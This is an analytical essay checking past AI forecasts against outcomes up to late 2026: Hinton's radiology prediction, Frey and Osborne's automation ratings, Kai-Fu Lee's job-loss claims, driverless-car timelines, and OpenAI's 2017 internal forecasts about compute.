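An earlier technology had already shown that a tool could do well in tests and still be of little use in a clinic. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection software for mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. The software marked suspicious areas for a radiologist to check, and in trials radiologists who used it had been more accurate than those working alone. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying for it in 2001. Radiologists received an extra $7 per screening mammogram, and by 2010 they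 were using the software on about 74% of US mammograms.

Mousa recounts how the software performed in ordinary practice. Researchers analysed 430,000 screening mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 from 200,000 women at 43 clinics in three states. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, biopsies rose by 20% but doctors found no more cancer than before. The clinics had chosen whether to adopt it, so other differences between them could have affected the result, but several other large clinical studies had similar findings. Researchers also compared the software with double reading, in which a second radiologist reads every film. The software led doctors to call back about 10% more patients without detecting more cancers, while a second reader caught more cancers with slightly fewer callbacks.

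The fault lay partly in how doctors responded to the software. In a 2004 experiment, 20 breast-screening specialists read a set of films with the computer's prompts and found barely half of the cancers. A different group read the same films without prompts and found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers that the computer had missed, which fits the explanation that unmarked films reassured the doctors, though some of the gap may have come from differences between the two groups. When the software did mark something, according to Wachter, a doctor afraid of missing a cancer may order a biopsy for a patient they would otherwise have cleared. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018.

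Much of this evidence was in print by 2016. It showed that accuracy in a controlled test was a poor guide to benefit in a clinic, and that doctors would adopt a tool of doubtful value if an insurer paid them to. It could not show that deep learning would fail, because the older programs used features that engineers had designed by hand, an approach that Hinton's network had outperformed in 2012.

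Newer systems have done much better. In a Swedish trial reported in 2023, researchers randomly assigned about 80,000 women to standard double reading or to a process in which AI read the mammogram first. If the AI found nothing suspicious, one radiologist signed off the result. Otherwise, two radiologists read it as usual. Wachter reports that screening with AI detected 20% more cancers and took 44% less reading work, or nearly 37,000 fewer readings. This is the best evidence for Hinton's view of what deep learning could do, and it came within his ten years. But a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The reduction came from dropping the second reader, so the same rule would not reduce the work in a screening programme that already uses only one.

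### Rules, insurance and payment

According to Mousa, the FDA had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology by 2025, about three quarters of all medical AI devices. The number was 25 in 2016, and the agency approved 253 more in the latest year covered by Issue Number One, a news site at the City University of New York's journalism school. Use grew more slowly. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all, while Issue Number One puts routine clinical use at around 30% in 2025. Both figures could be right, because the first includes radiologists who use AI only occasionally.

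Many AI tools slow radiologists down. Andrew Moriarity, who runs a radiology practice in Michigan and is optimistic about AI, told Issue Number One that the software adds work because doctors have to check its output. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, compared it to a backseat driver who keeps pointing out hazards, and said that useful help would mean taking over the driving.

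American rules make it hard to sell software that reads scans without a doctor. The FDA distinguishes assistive tools, which leave a licensed doctor to read the scan and sign the report, from autonomous tools, which work without one. Makers of assistive tools have to show that they perform as well as products already on the market. Makers of autonomous tools must also prove that the software won't interpret scans it can't read reliably, such as blurred ones. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and so falls outside radiology, is one of the few autonomous tools to have met this standard. It may examine only adults not previously diagnosed with such damage, and it needs two images of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If the image quality is poor, the software has to stop and refer the patient to a specialist. Developers also need new approval when they retrain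 a model, which keeps products behind the research.

Malpractice insurance and public payment rules are two further obstacles for hospitals. Malpractice insurers fear that one software fault could harm thousands of patients, and standard contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. The insurer Berkley sells a policy clause titled "Absolute AI Exclusion". Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. A hospital that let software sign its reports would lose its malpractice cover and a large part of its income.

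More accurate software would find it easier to satisfy the FDA, but the payment rule would still require a physician even if the software never made a mistake. Hinton's argument didn't cover who may sign a report, which a forecaster in 2016 could have learned from any hospital's billing department.

### Jobs and pay after ten years

American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists' average pay was $520,000, which Mousa puts at more than 48% above the 2015 level. US consumer prices rose by roughly 35% over that decade, so their buying power rose by nearer 10%.

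The 2026 figures show the same trend. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports average pay of $571,000 for 2025, up 9% in a year, and 7,469 open job advertisements in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. An economist quoted in the same article says the number of active radiologists has risen by about 10% in ten years, while the American College of Radiology puts the growth at 17.3% from 2014 to 2023. At the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models in radiology, the number of radiologists has grown from about 260 in 2016 to over 400.

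Pay is a more revealing measure than employment because the number of training places limits how many radiologists there can be. A moderate fall in demand might leave employment unchanged and instead lower pay or reduce vacancies. Neither pay nor vacancies have fallen. If AI has reduced the demand for radiologists at all, something else has more than made up for it.

The harm from following Hinton's advice would also have come late. Doctors already in training in 2016 would have kept entering the profession until about 2021. The American College of Radiology reports that the share of radiologists leaving the workforce each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. With nobody replacing them, a loss of 2.5% a year would have shrunk the profession by about 12% between 2021 and 2026, during a shortage. Programmes restarted at that point would have produced no new radiologists until the 2030s.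 Training programmes ignored the advice, but some students may have followed it. The New Republic's writer, a trainee radiologist, knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

### What faster reading would do to the need for radiologists

Suppose AI did make reading much faster. The effect on jobs would depend on how much of the work is reading and how many more scans doctors would order. Yee (2013), in *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images*, describes a study in which an observer followed radiologists through their working day and found that they spent 36.4% of it interpreting images. Much of the rest went on supervising scans, consulting other doctors, teaching and deciding how to carry out the scans that doctors had requested. If *s* is the share of time spent reading, and *f* is the fraction of the old reading time that remains,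 then:

work per scan = (1 − s) + s × f

With *s* at 0.36 and reading time cut in half, work per scan is 0.64 + 0.18 = 0.82 of what it was, a fall of 18%. It would then take 22% more scans (1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22) to keep the same radiologists as busy as before. If reading took no time, work per scan would be 0.64 of what it was, and it would take 56% more scans. The calculation assumes that the other work grows in proportion to the number of scans.

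The 36% figure deserves some suspicion. It comes from 14 staff radiologists at three hospitals in the Vancouver area, observed for about 154 hours in October and November 2012. All the shifts were in the daytime, when colleagues are around to interrupt, and they interrupted six times an hour on average. Readers at Works in Progress objected that the total included personal time, which was 7.1% of the day, and that teaching isn't part of every radiologist's job. Leaving out personal time raises the share to 39%. Yee notes that the researchers excluded interventional radiologists, who operate on patients using live images, though one reader complained that the study had included them.

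Remote work is a bigger problem for the figure. In a 2021 survey cited in RSNA's *International Perspectives on Remote Radiology*, nearly 40% of responding radiologists said they worked remotely. Someone reading scans at home supervises fewer examinations and talks to fewer colleagues, and may spend most of a shift on images. No comparable time study covers such a reader here, so the last two rows below use assumed shares to show how far the answer moves:

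| Share of time spent reading | Extra scans needed if reading takes half as long | Extra scans needed if reading takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 36% (Vancouver study) | 22% | 56% |
| 39% (without personal time) | 24% | 64% |
| 70% (assumed) | 54% | 233% |
| 90% (assumed) | 82% | 900% |

If reading images makes up 36% of radiologists' work, demand growth on a scale seen before would be enough to protect every job, even if reading were fully automated. If it makes up 90%, full automation would leave work for only one radiologist in ten, and demand would have to rise tenfold to keep them all employed. The reassuring result therefore applies much better to hospital radiologists with varied duties than to those who read scans remotely.

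Demand has grown substantially. American caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, slightly more than the 22% in the first row. There is an older precedent from the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital systems. Within a year, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans. According to Mousa, no radiologists lost their jobs, and imaging per insured American grew by 60% between 2000 and 2008. The usual wait for an X-ray report on patients discharged from emergency departments had fallen from 76 hours to 38, so doctors had more reason to order X-rays.

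This would be a demand response, though it is uncertain how much of the growth it explains. A radiologist commenting on Mousa's article at Works in Progress pointed out that the rise in CT and MRI scans was well under way before hospitals went digital.

A demand response to AI can explain only a little of the growth in scans since 2016. Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests that AI tools contributed by making scans cheaper and faster. But fewer than half of radiologists used any AI in 2024, and many who did saved no time, so AI had not made reading scans much cheaper for most patients. Demand grew mainly because the population was ageing, more Americans had health insurance, and emergency doctors ordered scans to protect themselves against lawsuits. Radiologists kept their jobs in this decade because the software did too little, the rules required a physician, and demand kept rising for reasons other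 than AI. The demand response will matter more in the next decade if AI starts to save radiologists a lot of time.

### Hinton's reply, and radiology as a guide to other jobs

Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected a "combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to interpret most medical images, making radiologists more accurate and much more efficient.

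The first part of this reply is a defence of the prediction but not of the advice, because a forecast about image analysis alone doesn't justify closing training programmes. His remark about already having plenty of radiologists was also about people, not image analysis. The second part is right about reading scans, as the Swedish trial shows. He also got the direction wrong on jobs, because employment, pay and vacancies all went up.

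Hinton has also revised his dates. In 2023 he gave deep learning another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists, which means 2033 to 2038. In a later discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he said he had underestimated the time by about a factor of three, which would change his original five years to 15 and the date to 2031. Wachter also thinks radiology will ultimately need fewer people, or the same number for far more scans, but he expects this to take several decades. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists could still look sensible one day, but not for students who would have followed it in 2016.

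Gans argues that Hinton was partly right, since diagnosis was a natural task for AI and AI has had a large effect on radiology compared with its other uses. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), Gans and two co-authors had examined Hinton's forecast and listed five roles that would remain for people in the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take and overruling the machine. They left open whether radiologists would fill those roles. Their forecast, which was based on the work radiologists do each day, was better than Hinton's.

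Gans also argues that other workers have reason to worry less because radiologists are thriving. People had called radiologists the canary in the coal mine, the first workers AI would displace. Gans reasons that a live canary means the air is safe, even though a dead one may have died of something other than gas.

Radiology indicates what will happen in other occupations only if they have similar protections. The law requires radiologists to be licensed, a payment rule specifies physicians, and insurers refuse to cover a machine working alone. A commenter on Mousa's article made this objection, and expected AI to affect workers without such protection, such as software developers, quite differently. Some of the protection depends on the software's weaknesses, because regulators would probably relax the rules if autonomous tools were shown to work well. But even then radiologists would have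 years of warning that most occupations would not get, so radiology is weak evidence against forecasts of mass job loss. In content moderation, which has no licensing barrier, Mousa reports that machines make 94% of decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram.

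## Forecasts of driverless vehicles and mass job loss, 2013 to 2018

Hinton's forecast covered one profession. Three years earlier, in *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne rated 702 occupations and put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation. Their premise, which resembled the scaling view, was that computers with enough data could already do almost any task that did not require complex perception and handling of objects, creative intelligence or social intelligence.

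### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Frey and Osborne began with O*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes the duties and skills of each occupation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations they felt confident about and labeled each one 1 if they judged that computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They also took nine O*NET scores for each occupation, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, to measure the three obstacles to automation. They then fitted a statistical model to the scores and labels of the 70 occupations and used it to estimate a probability of automation for all 702.

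Occupations with a probability above 0.7 counted as high risk and those below 0.3 as low risk. The high-risk group made up 47% of employment, the middle group 19% and the low-risk group 33%. The 702 occupations had about 138 million workers in 2010, so 47% was about 65 million jobs.

To check the model, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. It achieved a high average AUC of 0.89. This showed that their judgements followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right, because the model was tested only on whether it matched the labels.

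High-risk occupations scored an average of 32 for originality, compared with 51 for low-risk ones, and the gap for persuasion was similar. But high-risk occupations scored higher for manual dexterity, at 36 compared with 22, even though Frey and Osborne had listed handling objects as an obstacle to automation. In practice, an occupation looked safe if it required original ideas or dealing with people.

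Newspapers often reported the 47% as a forecast of job losses, but Frey and Osborne had explicitly declined to estimate how many jobs employers would automate. They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and gave the period only as "perhaps a decade or two." The 47% is hard to refute because that period could end anywhere between 2023 and 2033. The order in which they expected jobs to be automated is easier to test. They described the probability scale as a rough timeline, in which machines would replace most transport, office-support and factory workers in a first wave. After a slowdown, a second wave would begin only once machines had creative and social intelligence.

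### Later tests of the ratings

Other economists soon found that the figure depended heavily on the method. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn used a survey of individual workers' tasks, since people with the same job title often have different duties. Many workers in occupations thought to be at high risk also did things that machines did badly, such as dealing with customers. On this method, only 9% of US jobs were at high risk.

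Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, compared similar, later ratings of automation risk with employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew in every country. It rose by 18% in low-risk occupations and 6% in high-risk ones. The ratings gave some idea of which jobs would grow slowly, but employment in the high-risk group as a whole still grew.

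In *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*, Handel (2022) of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics found no general acceleration in job losses among US occupations that commentators had singled out as threatened. Frey and Osborne had given heavy-truck drivers a 79% probability of automation. American employers had about 1.6 million of these drivers in 2013 and about 2 million in 2023.

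### Kai-Fu Lee's forecasts

Kai-Fu Lee did forecast actual job losses, with dates. Lee is a computer scientist who ran Google's business in China before founding the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. His premise was that AI had moved from an era of discovery to an era of implementation, as he argued in *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, an IEEE Spectrum interview about his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. Many practitioners knew the algorithms, he said, so speed, execution, capital and access to data would now decide who succeeded.

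Kai-Fu Lee's forecasts about jobs varied. In November 2017 he told CNBC that AI would replace half of all human jobs within a decade, according to Futurism's *Former Google China President Says AI Will Take Over Jobs*. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reported a milder forecast from a conference talk, in which he said AI would be able to do half of current job tasks in 10 to 15 years. His book *AI Superpowers* said that within 15 years AI would be technically able to replace 40 to 50% of US jobs. He told IEEE Spectrum that about half of the world's jobs were in danger, but that it was debatable whether they would disappear in 15, 20 or 30 years. In January 2019 he told *60 Minutes* that the figure was 40% of the world's jobs, as Reisinger (2019) reported in *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years*.

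| Occasion | Forecast | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC, 2017 | AI takes over half of all jobs | November 2027 | Open for 11 more months, but nowhere near true |
| Conference talk | AI can do half of current job tasks | Late 2020s to early 2030s | Open |
| *AI Superpowers*, 2018 | AI is technically able to replace 40 to 50% of US jobs | 2033 | Open |
| IEEE Spectrum, 2018 | About half of the world's jobs are in danger | 2033 to 2048 | Open, and too loose to test before 2048 |
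| *60 Minutes*, 2019 | Automation replaces 40% of the world's jobs | January 2034 | Open |

The two claims differ in what they predict as well as in their dates. The book's forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and it could come true even if no employer acted on it. AI that could do half of the tasks in every job might not fully replace a single worker. For the CNBC forecast to come true, employers would also have to buy the systems, regulators would have to allow them, and displaced workers would have to not find other work that counts as the same job.

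Lee argued that competition would force every company to automate quickly, because the owner of a running AI system would pay only for servers, electricity and bandwidth. He thought people would have about one generation to invent new jobs, compared with a century or more in earlier technological revolutions. American truckers' unions were asking for a ban on testing autonomous trucks on highways, but he expected that a ban would only let China catch up and export the technology. His cost argument is good for pure software but weaker for trucks, which also need sensors, maintenance, insurance and permits.

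In March 2024, three years before the first deadline, an interviewer asked Lee whether his forecast of 50% still held. He replied, "It's actually uncannily accurate" (Ma, 2024, *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*). He supported this with a claim about opinion, that everybody had come to believe in that pace since generative AI appeared, and gave no count of jobs lost. He also said AI would probably eliminate white-collar jobs faster than blue-collar ones. This changed the forecast considerably, because his examples of repetitive jobs in 2018 had been truck-driving, telemarketing, dishwashing, fruit picking and assembly-line work.

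### Dates for driverless cars

Driving is the best test of these forecasts' timing. Frey and Osborne put transport in their first wave of automation. Lee told *60 Minutes* that people who drive for a living might feel the effects first, according to TheBlaze's *AI expert warns tech could replace 40 percent of world's jobs*. The people building driverless cars also gave dates.

Chris Urmson led Google's self-driving project, which began in 2009 and became the company Waymo in 2016. In a 2015 TED talk he said that his eleven-year-old son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure the boy would not need one. This was more a goal than a forecast, but it pointed to late 2019. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Urmson made a much better forecast at a conference in March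 2016, when he said that the wait might be three years or thirty, depending on where people lived, because the cars would start in places with good weather and easy roads.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, gave shorter and firmer timelines. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. In October 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he promised that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla missed both deadlines. It began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, using 10 to 12 cars, each with a Tesla employee on board. In August 2026, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be operating without those employees.

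That is more than eight years after Musk's first deadline, and a service in a few cities is still well short of complete autonomy. Musk's repeated forecasts of success within a year or two also count against him. Someone whose two-year forecast fails has learned that the remaining work was larger than expected, and should usually give a longer and wider range next time. Urmson did widen his range.

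### Fleet data and rare events

Musk based his confidence on a version of the scaling view. Tesla's customers drove cars fitted with cameras, so the company could collect far more examples of driving than a competitor with a few hundred test vehicles. In *Master Plan, Part Deux* (2016), Musk estimated that regulators worldwide would want about 6 billion miles of experience before approving self-driving cars, and said the fleet was gathering just over 3 million miles a day. At that rate, reaching the total would have taken about 2,000 days, until early 2022, or less time as Tesla sold more cars. In January 2026 he said safe unsupervised driving needed roughly 10 billion miles of training data.

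The argument's strength is that a large fleet encounters rare events often. An event that occurs once in a million miles would have occurred about three times a day in Tesla's 2016 fleet. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles. Waymo would have encountered the same event about ten times in that period.

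Yet Waymo carried passengers without a driver about five years before Tesla did, so the amount of driving data did not decide which company succeeded first. Waymo used lasers and radar as well as cameras, and detailed maps. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes having several kinds of sensor as indispensable. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that deploying such cars safely at scale takes more than better AI. He has an obvious interest in that view, but Waymo's earlier success supports it.

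Scaling laws help to explain why more data was slow to fix the remaining errors. If error falls as a power of the amount of data, then:

extra data needed = (desired reduction in error)^(1 ÷ exponent)

If the exponent is 0.35, near the top of the range that Hestness and colleagues measured in other fields, a tenfold reduction in error takes about 720 times as much data. If it is 0.07, near the bottom, the same reduction takes more than 10^14 times as much. Driving may have a different exponent, and better methods can reduce the error without extra data, but a developer whose car fails ten times too often may be much further from the goal than it appears. A demonstration drive reveals little about this, because a car that makes one serious mistake every 10,000 miles will complete most demonstrations perfectly but is still far too unsafe to use as a taxi.

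Proving that a car is safe takes a long time too. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND research institute, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet's true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, that chance has to be at most 5%:

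n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r = 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, estimated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was lower than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and a single death would raise the requirement. When the report came out, leaders at Google and Tesla were hoping for success within a few years. Waymo reached 271 million miles without a human driver in mid-2026.

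Less serious crashes are more common, so developers can learn from them sooner. In its own analysis of more than 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened. So Frey and Osborne's remark that algorithms could be safer drivers than people looks correct, at least for Waymo's cars on the roads the company has chosen.

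### Robotaxis in late 2026

Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that Waymo operated in 15 American cities in October 2026 and planned to enter 15 more. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. Tesla's robotaxi service is much smaller but growing fast. Its cars had driven a total of 380,000 miles without a supervisor inside by late July and over a million by 3 September, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*.

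| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles per week | 3.9 million (average, April to June 2026) | 558,000 (best week up to late October 2026) |
| Total miles | 271 million without a driver, by June 2026 | 10 million by December 2026, possibly including supervised miles |

The weekly figures come from *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). Musk said the race "was never a real contest" after Tesla drove more miles in Austin in one October week than Waymo had averaged there in the spring. Nationwide, Waymo was still driving about seven times as far as Tesla. Kothari puts Tesla's fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles, or about 0.13% of Musk's million robotaxis, mostly in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser.

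Even Waymo accounts for only about one in 16,000 of the roughly 63 billion miles that American vehicles cover each week. Its growth is also uneven. According to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), which uses the state regulator's data, Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. But rides had fallen over the summer, after Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months. In the third quarter, 47.9% of its miles in the state had no passenger aboard, and remote staff had to help a car about four times per 100 rides.

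This is some way from the near-zero running costs that Lee expected would force every company to automate. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, although those figures include other businesses and the cost of expansion. Permits also limit how fast Waymo can expand. It had planned to start a commercial service in London in September 2026 but still had no permit by the middle of that month, according to *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026).

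Trucks, which Lee named first, are further behind. Aurora, which Urmson co-founded after leaving Google, began hauling freight in Texas with nobody at the wheel in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request.

The forecasts about driving were wrong mainly in their timing. Driverless cars exist, they seem to be safer than human drivers, and the business is growing. They have so far had very little effect on drivers' jobs.

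### Why writing and programming came before driving

Driving took longer than expected, while other abilities arrived early. OpenAI's GPT-3 could write passable essays in 2020, GitHub's Copilot began suggesting code to programmers in 2021, and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 produced pictures from written descriptions in 2022. A small driverless taxi service opened before Copilot and DALL·E 2, so the expected order was not entirely reversed. But ChatGPT reached about 100 million users within about two months of its release in November 2022, while Waymo did not pass 20 million rides until early 2026. Restaurants and farms still employ large numbers of people to wash dishes and pick fruit.

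Frey and Osborne's ratings show the size of the mistake. They put the probability of automation at 77% for dishwashers and 89% for taxi drivers, but at only 8% for graphic designers and about 4% for writers and software developers. Lee, too, thought work requiring creativity or strategy was beyond AI.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post on the release of DALL·E 2 in April 2022 that the conventional wisdom a decade earlier was that AI would affect physical labour first, then cognitive labour, and perhaps one day creative work. It now looked as though this would happen "in the opposite order." Altman wrote this after seeing what the models could do, so his post explains the reversal but does not count as a successful forecast. His summary of the old view matches what Frey, Osborne and Lee had published.

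The mistake is surprising because forecasters who believed in the importance of data could have used it to predict that AI would automate writing well before dishwashing. The internet held trillions of words, billions of captioned pictures and a vast amount of program code, but nobody had a comparable record of how people use touch to handle a wet plate or a ripe peach.

Lee missed this because he thought of AI as a tool for one task with a measurable result. In an interview with WBUR (2018), he called it "a number cruncher" that looks at a single task, and advised people to choose work without clear right and wrong answers. A language model is also trained on a single task, predicting the next token, which has a right answer at every point in every text. But a model that does this well enough also learns to write essays, which have no single right answer.

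Frey and Osborne made the related assumption that the main obstacle to creative machines was that people would have to state their creative values clearly enough to put them into a program. This turned out to be unnecessary, since a network can pick up a style from examples without anyone defining it. They also wrote that a computer would need a store of knowledge as rich as a person's to make a subtle joke, and training on the internet later provided roughly that. They expected large databases of code to let algorithms learn programming eventually, but they gave this little weight in their ratings.

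Apart from the difference in data, software that writes is useful at a much higher error rate than software that drives, because a person can read a bad draft and throw it away, while a car's mistake may kill someone before anyone can correct it. Physical work is also harder to automate than it seems. Moravec had pointed out in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could match adults on intelligence tests and at checkers more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. Forecasters who considered dishwashing simple were judging by how easy it feels to people, who inherit the skills it requires from a very long evolution.

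### Employment in exposed jobs since ChatGPT

If AI learned to write and program first, the first job losses should appear in offices. Economists test this by rating how much of each occupation's work a language model could do, called its exposure, and comparing employment in more and less exposed occupations.

The strongest evidence of an effect comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used monthly records for millions of American workers from ADP, the country's largest payroll company. From late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones, and a November 2025 revision raised this to 16%. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison controlled for anything that affected all workers at a firm in a given month, and the pattern remained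 without technology companies. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) reached a similar result using a different method in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. They followed about 285,000 American firms through online career profiles and job advertisements, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate generative AI. Within six quarters, junior employment at adopters fell by roughly 8% relative to other firms, mostly because adopters hired fewer junior workers, while senior employment kept rising. Firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring, so this is weaker evidence that AI caused the decline than it looks.

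Two other teams found little effect of AI on the labor market. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users saved about 3% of their working time, but their earnings and hours did not change, and the data ruled out average effects of more than 1%. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution measured how fast the mix of American jobs was changing, by calculating how many workers would have to switch occupations to restore an earlier mix. The mix had been changing only slightly faster than when the internet arrived, and the change had started before ChatGPT.

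The findings conflict less than they seem to. If workers aged 22 to 25 hold one in twelve jobs in an exposed occupation, a 16% fall in their numbers lowers its total employment by only 1.3%, which a survey of the whole workforce could easily miss. The dispute is mainly about cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology firms had overhired during the pandemic, so critics argue that young programmers would have struggled anyway. The payroll study partly addresses this by excluding technology firms, but it cannot rule out that exposed occupations were also more sensitive to interest rates.

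Studies from 2026 report effects in the same range. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory of the AI company Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. Young people had become about 14% less likely to find a job in an exposed occupation, though this result was barely statistically significant. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

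These studies all use data from early 2026 or before, and the models have become much more capable since. Even so, a fall of 16% among the youngest workers in the most exposed jobs is far smaller than the loss of half of all jobs, and Lee's first deadline is 11 months away. His later forecast about white-collar work did identify the right group of workers.

### Lee's forecast that China would lead

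Lee also concluded that if the algorithms were common knowledge, the country with the most data and the hardest-working entrepreneurs should win, and he thought that was China. He told IEEE Spectrum that the average Chinese internet user spent half their time online in WeChat, an app for messages, payments, shopping, taxis and much else. Its owner, Tencent, could therefore know more about each user than Google did, and its users shared a language and culture.

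*AI Superpowers* predicted that by 2023 China would lead America by 60 to 40 in internet services and by 80 to 20 in perception, such as face recognition. The two countries would be level in autonomous machines, and America would keep a lead of 70 to 30 in business software. Some of these forecasts were reasonable. TikTok's recommendations became a model for American competitors, and by October 2025 the Chinese company Baidu was giving 250,000 driverless rides a week, about as many as Waymo had given that spring. But none of the four categories covered general models that write, draw and program, which attracted most of the money and attention.

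Records of clicks and payments like WeChat's help a company recommend products, but they were of limited use for language models, which learned mainly from public text that developers in any country could collect. Computing power was harder to obtain. In October 2022 the American government restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on those chips. Lee had listed capital and data among the things that would decide the race, but not access to chips.

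The gap is still fairly small. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. Chinese developers are some months behind them but lead in models that anyone can download. Lee was right that knowledge of the algorithms would spread, which helps explain how Chinese companies have stayed so close with fewer chips. He started a model developer, 01.AI, in 2023. By early 2025 it had largely given up training very large models and was selling business software built on DeepSeek's models.

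## OpenAI's internal forecasts of 2017

While Elon Musk was promising self-driving Teslas, he was also co-chair of OpenAI, a research laboratory he had helped found as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its leaders regularly emailed him updates. OpenAI (2024) published some of these emails while Musk was suing the company for moving away from its nonprofit structure. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026). OpenAI chose the emails to show what Musk had wanted for the company, so it had no obvious reason to favour accurate or inaccurate forecasts about AI.

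Most of the forecasts came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and head of research and one of the two students behind Hinton's ImageNet win in 2012. In February 2016, Musk wrote that he was surprised the field was taking so long to figure out concepts. Sutskever replied that concepts were only one of several obstacles. Researchers also had to solve unsupervised learning (learning from data without labels), transfer learning (using what a system learned on one task for another) and lifetime learning, and they were "doing pretty badly with language." He thought the field mainly lacked key ideas, which came from top people. He added that computers might also be too slow, but nobody could tell. He wrote that massive clusters of processors were worth having but "play a less important role."

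### How the Dota project changed Sutskever's view

By June 12, 2017, Sutskever had largely reversed this view. He now thought that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly.

A laboratory can use a cluster to run many small experiments at once or one large experiment fast. According to Sutskever, only the first use had worked until recently, so a university group could still compete with Google, whose only advantage was that it could try more variations. Then several research groups learned to split one training run across hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs). Each GPU usually calculates adjustments to the network from its own share of the examples, and the GPUs average their results before the next step. Facebook had just trained a large ImageNet network this way on 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency. Sutskever estimated that a laboratory could now run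 an experiment 100 times larger than one machine could handle, in about the same time. The smallest cluster that let a laboratory compete had therefore grown 10 to 100 times.

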